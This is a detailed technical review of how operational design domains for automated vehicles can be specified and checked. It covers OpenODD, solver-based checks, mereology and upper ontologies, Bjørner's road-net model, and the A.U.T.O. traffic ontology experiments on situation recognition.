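OpenODD lets a developer set the mode for the whole ODD or for individual attributes, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, so a specification could be permissive about air temperature and restrictive about the road surface. For the ODD as a whole, ASAM recommends considering restrictive mode. It also recommends stating numerical limits in either mode, since a permissive ODD with no limit on lane width would accept a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for most cars.

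Both modes apply only to attributes on the list. The concept paper quotes MUSICC, a British project that catalogued driving scenarios, for the view that a restrictive ODD also excludes real-world conditions missing from the list. A program cannot apply that rule, because a condition that has no attribute on the list, such as the fallen power cable, does not change any value in the tuple.

### Languages for people and machines

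Regulators need to read an ODD specification, and test software needs to process it. Irvine, Schwalb and colleagues (2021) proposed a "two-level" language for both. As Shakeri describes it, Irvine's part is structured natural language for readers such as regulators and system designers, while Schwalb's is a more formal version that a program can execute. Shakeri found the formal version hard to follow because it doesn't properly define terms it depends on, such as "situation" and "facts".

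According to *VeriODD*, Schwalb based the meaning of the language on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. ASAM's concept paper uses the same idea. If a table had one row for every possible situation, the ODD specification would be the condition in a query, and the ODD would be the rows that the query returns. This is the same construction as Shakeri's set of tuples.

One short example from ASAM reads:

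```
MODE Restrictive
INCLUDE PAS_1883.owl
SUITABLE motorway
UNSUITABLE junction
```

The second line loads a list of attributes, here the PAS 1883 taxonomy. The last line excludes junctions, along with every type of junction under that heading. The example would not work as a complete ODD, because a strict restrictive mode would exclude all weather, including a dry day.

The same notation can express exceptions, such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", which the PAS 1883 checklist had no way to record. Writers can also define their own categories from measurements. In one of ASAM's examples, rain is heavy when more than 5 mm falls per hour and the drops are over 1 mm across. PAS 1883 suggests a threshold of 7.6 mm/h, so a specification that excludes "heavy rain" is ambiguous unless it defines the term.

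This notation dates from the concept stage. Khastgir proposed the project to turn the concept into a standard, and it started in August 2022, according to ASAM's project page. ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and still lists it as the current version. Developers can write a specification as a spreadsheet, in ASAM's language for test scenarios, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, and can translate it between these formats. The standard also covers the operational domain, the current operational domain and the target operational domain. Each developer still has to choose a taxonomy, because ASAM did not set out to produce another one, as Shakeri (2024) noted in a talk.

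### Checking a situation with a solver

*VeriODD* presents a tool that carries out the check automatically. Its YAML format resembles OpenODD's but does not yet fully match version 1.0.0. Adapted to the motorway example, with two surfaces excluded, a specification would look roughly like this:

```yaml
allowed_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    pedestrian_present: false
    speed: < 60 km/h
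excluded_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface:
      - icy
      - flooded
motorway_system:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - allowed_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - excluded_conditions
```

The tool translates the specification and the current situation into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make all the formulas true together. The situation is inside the ODD if Z3 finds such values, and outside if Z3 proves that none exist.

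The paper's worked example is a parking assistant. Its domain requires a curve and a parking area longer than 12 metres, and it excludes any case where the surface has a puddle or snow *and* the location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The current situation is a 13-metre parking area on the shoulder of a curve, with snow on the surface. It meets both requirements but also matches the exclusion, so Z3 finds no solution and the situation is outside the domain. Snow in another location would have been acceptable, which a reader skimming the exclusions could easily miss.

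Rafie and colleagues, who built the tool, tested it on batches of 10 to 5,000 situations, using a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also ran 145 tests that compared the tool's translations with the expected output. These results suggest that the translation is correct and fast, but the tests didn't check whether the original YAML describes the right conditions.

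This way of using a solver can mislead when information is missing. Suppose the car cannot determine the road surface, and the program gives Z3 only "motorway, no pedestrian, 55 km/h". Z3 can then fill in any surface that satisfies the formula, such as one that is neither icy nor flooded, and report a solution. This shows only that the car *could* be inside its ODD. A safer program would instead use Z3 to search for a surface that puts the car outside, and treat the car as inside only if no such surface exists.

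A solver can also check the specification itself before any car is on the road. If one statement requires a speed of at least 80 km/h and another allows at most 60 km/h, no situation satisfies both, so the ODD is empty.

Comparing two ODDs works in a similar way. In an example from ASAM, a city expects automated cars to cope with fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic, but one car's ODD excludes all four. A solver could search for situations that occur in the city but are outside the car's ODD, and it would find many. The example also gives a speed of 60 km/h for the city and 50 km/h for the car. The city's figure is the speed of the surrounding traffic, while the car's is its own top speed, so the difference is not a gap. A program that compared every value labelled "speed" would reject the car for the wrong reason.

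Merging two features' ODDs attribute by attribute can also permit conditions that neither feature can handle. Suppose one feature may drive on highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another may drive on urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The merged ODD would allow 130 km/h on a highway in the rain. ASAM's version ties each speed limit, and the permission to drive in rain, to its own type of road.

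### Where attribute lists run out

Suppose an ambulance has stopped in the ego lane, facing the wrong way. PAS 1883 has an attribute for the presence of special vehicles, but it applies equally to an ambulance parked properly on the other side of the road. Adding the lane type and direction of travel does not distinguish the two cases, because those attributes describe the road, not the ambulance.

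A tuple has a fixed number of entries, but the number of road users around a car keeps changing. Engineers therefore summarise the traffic, for instance as a density or as the presence of a certain type of vehicle. The summary omits each vehicle's lane and the direction it is facing.

An engineer could add an attribute called "ambulance facing the wrong way in ego lane". That would cover this ambulance but not a fire engine, or an ambulance stopped across the next lane. Covering ten types of road user, three positions and three directions would take 90 such attributes. A situation with two road users, such as a cyclist squeezing past the ambulance, would have 90 × 90, or 8,100, combinations.

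A language that could refer to individual objects would need only one sentence: there is a lane that contains both the ego vehicle and an ambulance facing against the lane's direction of travel. Shakeri's grammar has no equivalent of "there is" and no statement that relates one object to another. The more general conditions in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* don't provide this either, because each applies to a whole point and not to the separate objects in a scene. The European Patent Office's *Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a published patent application, describes a system that takes this approach. It expresses both the ODD and a recorded driving scene in the same ontology language, then matches the road layout and individual road users against the ODD. The abstract gives no evidence of how well it works.

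Attribute lists can be extended with code. ASAM's concept paper lets a specification call functions written in an ordinary programming language, so a function could detect an ambulance driving the wrong way and return true or false. The specification would stay short, but reviewers would have to read the code to find out what the specification excluded.

ASAM also distinguishes an ODD, which lists the kinds of road user that may appear, from a scenario, which describes what they do. The ambulance's position therefore arguably belongs in a test scenario, and the ODD only needs to cover whether ambulances may appear. The developer would then have to either exclude every ambulance, which would rule out most public roads, or accept ambulances in any position, including this one.

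## What do endurants, perdurants and mereology add to a list of conditions?

Endurants, perdurants and mereology let an engineer refer to individual things, to what is happening to them, and to how they fit together. An attribute list can't do this, so it could not single out the ambulance facing the wrong way in the ego lane. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed general theories of all three, so engineers can borrow categories instead of inventing new ones for each vehicle.

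### Things that persist and things that unfold

An *endurant* is an entity that is wholly present at each moment it exists, such as a car or a stretch of road. A *perdurant* is an entity that unfolds in time, such as an overtaking manoeuvre. In *Domain Modeling*, Bjørner (2026) suggests telling the two apart by imagining that time is frozen. The whole car would still be there, but only a fragment of the manoeuvre would.

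The same word can name both an endurant and a perdurant. Bjørner (2018) points out in *Domain Analysis & Description* that "aircraft" can mean the endurant parked at the gate, the perdurant flying through the sky, or an attribute in an airline's timetable. "Traffic" has a similar double use in PAS 1883. Traffic density can be measured at a single moment by counting the vehicles on a kilometre of road, but flow rate can only be measured over time, because it is the number of vehicles that pass in an hour.

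DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, is an *upper ontology*, an account of the most general categories that any subject needs. According to Kassel's *Integration of the DOLCE top-level ontology into the OntoSpec methodology* (2005), it came out of WonderWeb, a research project that ran from 2001 to 2003. Its developers wrote it in a logic that can distinguish what must be true from what could be true. Versions in other formal languages followed, but Kassel considers the original the richest.

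DOLCE links endurants to perdurants through *participation*, written PC(x, y, t), which means that endurant x participates in perdurant y throughout time t. Its main axioms are:

- If PC(x, y, t), then x is an endurant, y is a perdurant, and both exist at t.
- A perdurant has at least one participant whenever it exists.
- Every endurant participates in some perdurant at some time.
- Whatever participates throughout a period also participates in every shorter period within it.

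The ego vehicle and the lorry it passes are participants in a nine-second overtaking, not parts of it. The overtaking's parts are shorter perdurants, such as pulling out, drawing level and returning to the lane.

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), an ISO/IEC standard, makes a similar division between *continuants*, which persist through time, and *occurrents*, which unfold in it. Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek, in *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, give a motor vehicle as an example of a continuant and its sustained operation as an example of an occurrent. BFO links the two through a relation in which an object participates in a process at some time. The two divisions don't match exactly, because BFO treats a quality such as a vehicle's weight as a continuant that depends on the vehicle, while DOLCE puts qualities in a separate category from endurants and perdurants.

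Some philosophers, called perdurantists, reject this division. They hold that cars are spread out in time just as overtakings are, so the car on the road today is only one slice of a four-dimensional object. Al-Debei, Al Asswad and colleagues (2012), in *Conceptual Modelling and the Quality of Ontologies*, defend this view with the example of a car that changes colour. If the car before the change is identical to the car afterwards, the two should share every property, yet their colours differ. The usual reply is that a car has a colour *at a time*, and being red on Monday does not contradict being blue on Tuesday. Al-Debei and colleagues also rebuilt a bookstore ontology in the four-dimensional style and judged the result more expressive and reusable. This was a single retail example, compared by analysis, so it is weak evidence about road vehicles. Engineers already talk about cars and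 manoeuvres as different kinds of thing, and a specification that keeps them apart is probably easier for them to check.

### Parts, wholes and the hard shoulder

Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes. Bjørner credits it mainly to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski (1886–1939). The classical version needs only one basic relation, P(x, y), which means that x is part of y. Two things *overlap*, written O(x, y), if they share a part. The axioms are:

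- Everything is part of itself: P(x, x).
- Two different things cannot be parts of each other: P(x, y) ∧ P(y, x) → x = y.
- A part of a part is a part of the whole: P(x, y) ∧ P(y, z) → P(x, z).
- If y is not part of x, some part of y lies entirely outside x: ¬P(y, x) → ∃z (P(z, y) ∧ ¬O(z, x)).
- Any things whatever have a sum, which is a whole that overlaps something exactly when at least one of those things does.

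These axioms help determine whether the person on the hard shoulder is on the motorway. If the shoulder is part of the carriageway and the carriageway is part of the motorway, the shoulder is part of the motorway. An engineer who adds the rule "whatever is on a part is on the whole" can then derive that the person is on the motorway. If the specification excludes the shoulder from the motorway, the derivation fails. An author who uses mereology has to state whether the shoulder is part of the motorway, which the phrase "on the road" leaves open, but the axioms don't settle which answer is right.

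The last axiom implies that a lane in Kent and a bridge in Osaka together make up a single object. Highway engineers don't need such objects, so practical models often leave the axiom out.

Classical parthood has no reference to time, so it can't represent lane 2 ceasing to be part of the road when contractors dig it up in March. DOLCE therefore adds a time to parthood between endurants, so that the lane can be part of the road in February but not in April. Parthood between perdurants doesn't need a time, because pulling out is always part of the overtaking it belongs to.

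Classical mereology also can't express that two things are connected. Two links of a motorway that meet end to end share no part, and neither do two roads in different countries. Engineers describing a road network have to add connection as a further relation. In Bjørner's method, "mereology" covers connections as well as parts, and his road example is mostly about connections.

### Bjørner's road net, step by step

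Bjørner, of the Technical University of Denmark, has worked for about 15 years on a method for describing a domain before anyone writes requirements for software that will operate in it. His case studies include railways, oil pipelines, container terminals and swarms of drones. The running example in his book is a road transport system, though the book is not about ODDs or learned controllers.

The analyst begins with the *parts*. Bjørner's transport system consists of a road net and a collection of automobiles. The net consists of *hubs* (intersections or the ends of streets) and *links* (the stretches of road between neighbouring hubs). He treats hubs, links and automobiles as atomic, meaning that he has no reason to divide them for this purpose. For another purpose, he divides an automobile into its engine train, chassis, body, doors and wheels.

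Every part then receives a *unique identifier*. Two white vans of the same model have different identifiers even if all their other recorded properties match. An attribute list can give the number of vans, but it cannot record that the van now ahead is the one that was behind a minute ago.

The *mereology* of a part is a record of the identifiers of the parts to which it is related. A link's record contains exactly two distinct hubs, along with the automobiles that may use it. A hub's record contains any number of links, including none, and an automobile's record contains the hubs and links along which it might travel. The records must agree. For every hub h and link ℓ in the net:

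ℓ ∈ links(h) ↔ h ∈ hubs(ℓ)

A program could use this axiom to reject a map in which a slip road leads to a junction that has no record of the slip road. It could also check for isolated hubs or a disconnected net. But requiring two *distinct* hubs excludes a road that loops back to the junction where it began, so a modeller would have to place an artificial hub somewhere along the loop.

Bjørner calls a mereology *fixed* if these relations never change, and *varying* if someone can add or remove hubs and links. The choice depends on the purpose of the model. He uses a fixed mereology for traffic on an existing net and a varying one for the construction of new roads.

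*Attributes* are the remaining measurable properties. Bjørner sorts them with a scheme from the computer scientist Michael Jackson, according to how their values change.

| Category | How the value changes | Bjørner's road example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never changes | The year of a link's first construction |
| Inert | Someone or something outside sets a new value | A link's name, which a road authority chooses |
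| Reactive | It responds to outside influences | Wear and tear; "icy and slippery" |
| Autonomous | The entity changes it of its own accord | A car's velocity, if the driver counts as part of the car |
| Biddable | Someone prescribes a value, which may not take hold | A driver brakes, but the car fails to halt |
| Programmable | Someone prescribes a value, which does take hold | A car's position on a link, its velocity and its direction |

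Velocity appears in the table as both autonomous and programmable because Bjørner classifies it differently in two examples. The category therefore depends on the model as well as the property. For a car on ice, "biddable" fits better than "programmable", which would exclude the hazard that the car might not slow down when the controller commands it to. "Biddable" also separates the speed the controller requests from the speed the car reaches, which Shakeri's single speed attribute did not do.

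The categories could also help an ODD's author decide which attributes a car must monitor as it drives, although Bjørner doesn't discuss this. The car can look up static and inert attributes on a map, if the map is current, but it has to keep observing reactive ones, because a road that was dry at the last junction may be icy at the next.

In the 2018 paper, Bjørner also distinguishes an aircraft's actual altitude from the altitude an instrument records and the altitude a display shows. He defines functions from actual values to recorded ones, but none in the other direction, because a recording can be wrong. Similarly, an ODD condition such as "surface = dry" concerns the actual surface, but the car has only a recorded value to check.

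The last step turns parts into *behaviours*. For each part whose behaviour matters, the analyst writes a process that runs over time and can exchange messages with others. The process starts from the part's identifier, mereology and attributes. An automobile at a hub, for example, can continue round the hub, leave it to enter a link, or disappear from the net. If it enters a link, it sends the time to both the hub and the link, which record the time in their histories. These histories must match the automobile's own, so if the automobile's history places it on a link at a certain time, the link's history must also place it there at that time, and vice versa.

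Behaviours consist of *actions* and *events*. Actions are planned changes of state, such as leaving a hub. Events are sporadic changes of state, such as a mudslide that blocks a link or a power cut that disables a traffic signal.

Formal notation does not prevent mistakes by itself. Bjørner defines a car's position on a link as a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, but cars in his model enter a link at 0, which the definition forbids. The error is easy to fix, but someone has to run a checker or read closely to find it, as with the misprinted radius in PAS 1883.

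### The motorway example, rebuilt

No one has published the following model of the motorway. It extends Bjørner's definitions to an ODD, which he does not do himself.

Let A and B be neighbouring junctions 2 km apart. The carriageway from A to B is a link, *m*, and the carriageway in the other direction is a separate link. Bjørner's links are atomic, so the model has to divide *m* into lane 1, lane 2 and a hard shoulder, and record which of these are adjacent.

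Bjørner gives each link a *state*, the set of directions in which it is currently open to traffic. The state of *m* is {(A, B)}. A two-way road has the state {(A, B), (B, A)}, and a closed road has the empty set. He also defines a *state space*, the set of all states the link can take, and calls a link one-way if this space has one element. But that test also counts a road that is permanently open both ways as one-way, because it has only one state. A better test is whether every non-empty state consists of the same single direction.

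A car's position on a link consists of the hub behind it, the link, the fraction of the link it has covered, and the hub ahead. If the ego vehicle is 800 m past junction A, its position is (A, *m*, 0.40, B). An ambulance 80 m ahead that faces the ego vehicle has the position (B, *m*, 0.56, A), because it is 1,120 m from junction B. Its direction, (B, A), does not belong to the state of *m*. The general condition for wrong-way travel is:

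∃v ∃ℓ (on(ego, ℓ) ∧ on(v, ℓ) ∧ (from(v), to(v)) ∉ state(ℓ))

The condition holds when some vehicle is on the same link as the ego vehicle and points in a direction that the link does not allow. An engineer can replace the link with a lane to restrict the condition to the ego lane. The condition covers a fire engine, a lost driver's car or several such vehicles at once. It does not cover an ambulance stopped on the other carriageway, which is a different link. The position includes only the direction in which a vehicle points, so detecting a car that reverses along the shoulder while facing the right way would need another attribute.

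Roadworks can change either the state or the mereology. If contractors close lane 2 with cones for one night, the lane is still part of *m*, but its state is empty. If they dig it up, it is no longer part of *m* until they rebuild it, and lane 1 no longer has a neighbouring lane. In both cases, an attribute list would show the number of lanes falling from two to one, but not which lane had gone or whether the ego vehicle was in it.

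The specification needs a perdurant to represent overtaking. It can introduce an overtaking *o*, with the ego vehicle and a particular lorry as participants, and divide it into phases. It can then state that if fog closes in during *o*, the car must return to lane 1 before it stops. A tuple of current values may be the same for a car passing a lorry and a car cruising beside one in lane 2. An engineer could add a yes-or-no attribute for overtaking, but it would not identify the lorry or the phase.

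With histories, a condition can also specify a duration. The condition "the lane lines have been missing for more than five seconds", which could not be written in Shakeri's grammar, becomes a requirement on every entry in the lane's history over the last five seconds. Whether the condition is found to hold then depends on how often the car records an entry, which Bjørner leaves open for his own traffic histories.

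The person on the hard shoulder is harder to model. Bjørner separates living species from parts, leaves them largely unanalysed, and excludes psychology from his domains. He also observes that a person's mereology would include all other people and all artefacts, because "humans cannot be tamed" into not interacting with them. The modeller therefore has to add pedestrians as a new kind of entity and decide which of their relations matter, such as their relation to the lane or shoulder they stand on.

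Kassel's distinction between essential and contingent properties clarifies the rule that prohibits pedestrians. A property is *essential* to a kind of thing if every instance must have it, and *contingent* if every instance could have it but need not. Prohibiting pedestrians is arguably essential to being a motorway, while being free of pedestrians is contingent. Shakeri's formula replaced the prohibition of pedestrians with their absence.

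| Situation | Attribute list | Road-net model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance facing the wrong way in the ego lane | Special vehicle present | The vehicle, its lane and a direction that the lane does not allow |
| Lane 2 unavailable | Number of lanes = 1 | Which lane, whether it is closed or gone, and what lies next to it |
| Overtaking in progress | At most a yes-or-no entry | Participants, phase and starting time |
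| Lane lines missing | Lines visible = false | A history that shows how long they have been missing |
| Rain at 5 mm/h | One comparison | The same comparison |

The last row shows that much of an ODD gains nothing from these concepts. Rain, temperature and light level are properties of a place, and a list with numerical limits describes them well. A mixed specification, with a list for the weather and relations for the traffic, would save much effort.

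### What the extra detail costs

The car has to perceive more. Its software needs only to detect the ambulance to evaluate "special vehicle present", but for the wrong-way condition it also has to assign the ambulance to a lane and estimate which way it is facing, and each step can go wrong. The tracking software can also mix up the identifiers of two white vans that pass each other, which makes both of their histories false.

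Checking one scene against the specification is manageable. With 20 other vehicles, a condition on single vehicles takes 20 checks, and a condition on ordered pairs takes 20 × 19 = 380. It is harder to check whether any situation can satisfy the specification at all. A solver such as Z3 can decide this when the specification uses a fixed list of attributes and simple limits. Once a formula can refer to any number of vehicles and to arbitrary relations among them, no algorithm can decide it in every case. Engineers then have to restrict the language or set a maximum number of vehicles, which adds another assumption about the road.

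Bjørner's method also requires more of the modeller, who must prove that different sorts of part do not overlap and that the types of attribute are distinct. The model depends on observations that an analyst makes, such as deciding that something is a link, and Bjørner describes these operations as mental and not computable. A car that uses the model on the road would need software to make these observations from sensor data.

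Conditions that refer to perdurants are also hard to check because a perdurant unfolds over time. When a car ahead begins to move out, only part of its manoeuvre has happened, and that part could belong to an overtaking, a lane change or a swerve round debris. The ego vehicle can identify its own manoeuvre from its plan, but it has to predict those of other vehicles. It may therefore be unable to determine reliably whether a condition such as "no other vehicle is overtaking" holds when this matters most.

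### SAE J3016 in BFO

Trypuz and colleagues rebuilt the vocabulary of the driving standard SAE J3016 on BFO, an upper ontology, in machine-readable form because they found that the standard lacks some important distinctions. For example, it often uses one name, such as "parking assistance", for both a function of the car and the process of performing that function.

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) distinguishes *roles* from *dispositions*. A person has a role because of their circumstances, and can gain or lose it without any physical change. A disposition depends on a thing's physical make-up, and usually only a physical change can remove it. In an example from SAE J3016, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. In BFO terms, the person has that role because they are in the car while the system is engaged, whether or not they are paying attention.

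A *capability* is a disposition that is useful to its bearer or user, and a *function* is a disposition that exists because someone designed it for a purpose. Trypuz and colleagues treat the dynamic driving task as a capability that either a human driver or an automated system can realise in the process of driving. The official version of BFO doesn't include capabilities, so they adopted the category from more recent work in the BFO community.

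These distinctions clarify cases that an ODD alone describes poorly, although these applications go beyond the paper. A sleeping passenger who is supposed to take over from a Level 3 system still has that role but cannot perform it while asleep. A car with a broken camera has lost a disposition. The Chinese standard already covers both cases, and BFO's categories explain why they differ from rain or road type.

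The evidence for the ontology is modest. Its developers mapped the standard's definitions to it, used it to analyse examples from the standard, and checked that the machine-readable version contains no contradictions. A consistent vocabulary can still omit conditions that matter on the road. The developers list PAS 1883 among the standards that later work could cover, so the ontology does not yet cover the detailed attributes of an ODD. It is more useful for stating who or what is driving than where the car may drive.

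### Continuous motion, missing attributes and the limits of upper ontologies

Bjørner restricts his method to "discrete dynamics" and essentially rules out phenomena whose properties vary continuously in time, as a car's position and speed do. He does list velocity and acceleration as attributes and acknowledges that behaviours must respect the continuous flow of traffic, but he models traffic histories as a series of samples. Two cars approaching each other in one lane, each at 60 km/h, close the gap by about 33 metres every second. With one sample per second, they could be 15 metres apart in one entry and 18 metres past each other in the next, and the history would not show the collision.

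The usual reply is to use a *hybrid* model, which combines discrete changes with differential equations. Each phase of overtaking becomes a mode, in which the equations dx/dt = v and dv/dt = a describe how position and speed change. Bjørner's parts and relations would still establish which vehicles and lanes are involved.

The difference matters for the ambulance 80 metres ahead. Excluding reaction time, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres. On ice it might manage only 1 m/s² and need about 96 metres. The controller can infer from the attribute "icy and slippery" that something has changed, but it needs the equation to predict that the car will hit the ambulance. Hybrid models are harder to analyse, though. In general no algorithm can determine every state such a model can reach, so engineers work with simplified dynamics or with bounds on the reachable states.

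Choosing attributes is a separate problem that more mathematics doesn't solve. Bjørner estimates that an endurant has about a hundred conceivable attributes, and the analyst selects "a modest subset". Another analyst may select different ones for much the same domain, and Bjørner accepts that many of these judgements are subjective. If nobody thought of fallen power cables, the model has no identifier, mereology or attribute for them.

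General categories partly solve this problem. A specification could exclude any solid object in the ego lane that the software cannot classify, which would cover the cable without naming it. A plain list could also include an "unknown object" attribute, so the main advantage of an ontology is that it makes the gap easier to notice. Neither approach helps if the sensors miss a thin black cable on wet asphalt.

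Bennett and Sindoni, in *Ontology as Structure, Domain and Definition*, make a more basic criticism of upper ontologies such as DOLCE and BFO. They grant that these ontologies can be very effective at preventing confusion between kinds of entity, but argue that a term such as "participates" does little to support computation, because its axioms mostly specify which categories the relation connects and a few general properties. They add that the term may not even have quite the same meaning in DOLCE and BFO.

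Their criticism applies to the overtaking. From PC(ego, *o*, t), a program can infer that the ego vehicle exists at t and that *o* is a perdurant, but not when *o* began or whether two given paths count as an overtaking. The criticism applies less to Bjørner's road net because its axioms set specific requirements, such as exactly two hubs per link. His behaviours still need rules for recognising them in sensor data.

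Bennett and Sindoni propose starting from a mathematical model of continuous time and three-dimensional space. They represent each object as a function that gives the region the object occupies at each moment, and they define further concepts from these functions. An engineer could define overtaking this way, as an interval in which one car starts behind another moving the same way, passes alongside it and ends up in front. A program could then test recorded paths against that definition.

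Critics of such models object that perfectly sharp regions do not exist. Bennett and Sindoni answer that the objects and categories of other ontologies are idealised too. For instance, at a microscopic scale it is unclear whether two objects touch. This seems a fair reply for roads, because any computer model has to give a lane a definite edge, even where the paint has worn away.

Bennett and Sindoni concede that their framework probably needs an account of possibility, because it describes only one course of events. An ODD needs one too. "The car can stop before it reaches the ambulance" may be true even if the ambulance drives off and the car never brakes, so the paths the vehicles actually took are not enough to determine whether it is true.

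## Can traffic ontologies recognise situations and measure test coverage?

Traffic ontologies can recognise situations in recorded traffic, but the programs that do this are often slow, and the main experiments don't show how often the results are correct. Ontologies can also help measure test coverage, the share of listed conditions that a set of tests includes. This measure doesn't account for conditions missing from the list.

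### A traffic ontology applied to drone recordings

The condition for wrong-way travel in the previous section referred to vehicles, lanes and directions. A program can evaluate such conditions only if these concepts are defined in a form it can process. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines them for city traffic with the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.).

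A.U.T.O. is written in OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies. OWL 2 uses *description logic*, a family of logics restricted in what they can express so that a program can always reach an answer. The ontology defines concepts, for instance a driver as a human who drives a vehicle. The data consist of facts about individuals, such as "h is a human", "v is a vehicle" and "h drives v". A program called a *reasoner* combines the definitions with the data and derives that h is a driver, which the data do not state.

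Westhofen and colleagues found no upper ontology that suited their purpose, so they organised A.U.T.O. around the six-layer model, an existing scheme for describing urban traffic.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | A lane or a traffic sign |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A kindergarten |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks |
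| 4 | Dynamic objects | A cyclist |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Heavy rain |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio message from a traffic light |

The team used *criticality phenomena* to decide which concepts the ontology needed, since the layers don't determine this. These phenomena are factors, or combinations of factors, associated with greater danger on the road. Earlier work had catalogued about 300 of them in ordinary language, and the team formalised 16. Each concept added this way has a documented reason for being in the ontology.

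Some of the 16 have exact definitions, such as a pedestrian hidden from view by another object. Others are too broad or too vague to define exactly. For "misconduct", the team listed only two sufficient conditions, one of which is driving at night without lights. They counted every pedestrian or cyclist within 4 metres of a driveable lane as a "vulnerable road user with road access", including people who are only waiting for a bus. They set the threshold for heavy rain at 10 mm/h, higher than the figures in PAS 1883 and ASAM's example.

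One of the rules covers cyclists who ride over a pedestrian crossing as if they had priority, which German law gives them only if they dismount. The rule compares two successive *scenes*, or snapshots. In the earlier scene, the cyclist is on a lane that is not for vehicles, such as a pavement. In the later one, the same cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing, and their path intersects that of a driver on the road being crossed. A.U.T.O. has a separate record of the cyclist for each scene and links the two with a relation called "identical to".

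Reasoners are poorly suited to geometry, so ordinary Python code first calculates, for example, whether a parked van blocks someone's view. It adds the results to the data as facts, and the reasoner derives what follows from them. These two steps repeat until neither adds anything new.

The team tested the software on inD, a collection of drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Aachen, Germany. They chose 16 short scenarios with 361 road users, about three minutes of traffic in total, and sampled one scene per second, which gave 183 scenes. They left out criticality phenomena that need more than one scene to recognise, such as the cyclist rule. The software found 114,922 instances of the remaining phenomena, or 628 per scene.

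This total is less informative than it looks because, at each intersection, between 76% and 95% of the instances in the published breakdown were lane markings or other infrastructure hidden from a road user. A hidden lane marking usually matters much less than a hidden child, and the team themselves question whether their definitions are specific enough. They also report an average of 1.74 phenomena per scene and road user, but this divides by all 361 road users, most of whom were absent from any given scene. The breakdown by intersection gives between 17 and 50 phenomena per scene and road user.

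The paper doesn't compare the software's results with human judgements, so it gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases. In one example, a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who appears from behind parked vehicles. The software found that the parked vehicles had hidden the car and the pedestrian from each other, that their relative speed was high and that they came close. But it did not find "strong braking", because the car's deceleration was slightly below the threshold of 4.61 m/s².

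The evidence that these phenomena precede danger is also thin. Of 1,386 pairs of a car and a pedestrian, eight were on intersecting paths. Something blocked the view in seven of those eight pairs, but also in 846 of the other 1,378. The correlation between blocked views and intersecting paths was 0.04, and eight cases are too few to show whether blocked views matter. In a separate timing comparison, small distances began on average 0.87 seconds after blocked views, but the standard deviation was 5.83 seconds, so the order varied a great deal.

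The experiment also treated the drone data as a perfect record of the traffic. A drone sees the whole junction from above, but a car's own sensors miss whatever is behind the parked vehicles.

### How long do queries over time take?

Many situations, such as overtaking, can only be understood as a sequence of events. *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines A.U.T.O. with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". For example, a query for passing a parked vehicle requires the parked vehicle to be in front of the moving one at some point, and then beside it until the parked vehicle is behind.

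The team wanted to use such queries to evaluate test drives. A requirement often has the form "in situation X, the car must do Y", so the software must first find X in the recording.

They tested four queries on simulated traffic because their real drone data were proprietary and did not let them vary the number of road users. Each simulation covered 20 seconds at a T-junction or a crossroads, with ten snapshots per second. The fastest query took 25.54 seconds. The slowest query, for vehicles that changed lanes without signalling, exceeded the ten-hour limit in all but the smallest version of the crossroads simulation.

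The main difficulty is the number of candidate answers to a query. One version of the T-junction contains 46 individuals, including the lanes and other fixed objects. A query about three of them has 46³ (97,336) candidate answers, and the software may have to check each one at 200 moments. For the lane-change query, a quick first pass excluded 99.71% of the candidates, which left about 280 for the slow, exact check.

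In 2025 Westhofen, Jung and Neider introduced a faster method in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*. It avoids many of the slowest checks by splitting each query into a part about the current moment and a part about the rest of the recording. The table gives the running times for the largest cases that both methods finished.

| Query | Junction | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
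| Path intersects that of a pedestrian or cyclist | T-junction | 626 s | 17 s |
| Passing a parked vehicle | T-junction | 2,938 s | 133 s |
| Turning right | T-junction | 1,420 s | 904 s |
| Changing lanes without signalling | T-junction | 13,409 s | 4,971 s |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Crossroads | 31,733 s | 7,207 s |

Three other cases had exceeded ten hours with the old method, and the new method solved them in 3.5 to 7.9 hours. In the remaining cases it was about 19 times faster on average, although the speedup varied widely and was less than twofold for right turns.

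A query that takes two hours is usable for evaluating recorded test drives but too slow for a car on the road. These experiments also measured the queries' speed but not their accuracy. The simulator supplied every vehicle's position, so the experiments didn't test the effect of detection errors, such as confusing a parked van with one waiting at a light.

### Why can't a reasoner conclude that nobody is there?

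One example requirement from Westhofen and colleagues is that a car should adapt its speed wherever the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed. A database query normally treats anything without a record as false, so if no row lists a pedestrian, the answer is that there are none. OWL reasoners instead follow the *open-world assumption*, which treats a fact not known to be true as unknown rather than false.

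Suppose the motorway car has records of two road users within 150 metres, a lorry v₁ and a van v₂. A reasoner cannot derive that a pedestrian is there. It also cannot derive that no pedestrian is there, because the records don't rule out other road users. The person on the hard shoulder may be present but undetected. Westhofen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a learned perception system fails to recognise someone in a carnival costume as a person.

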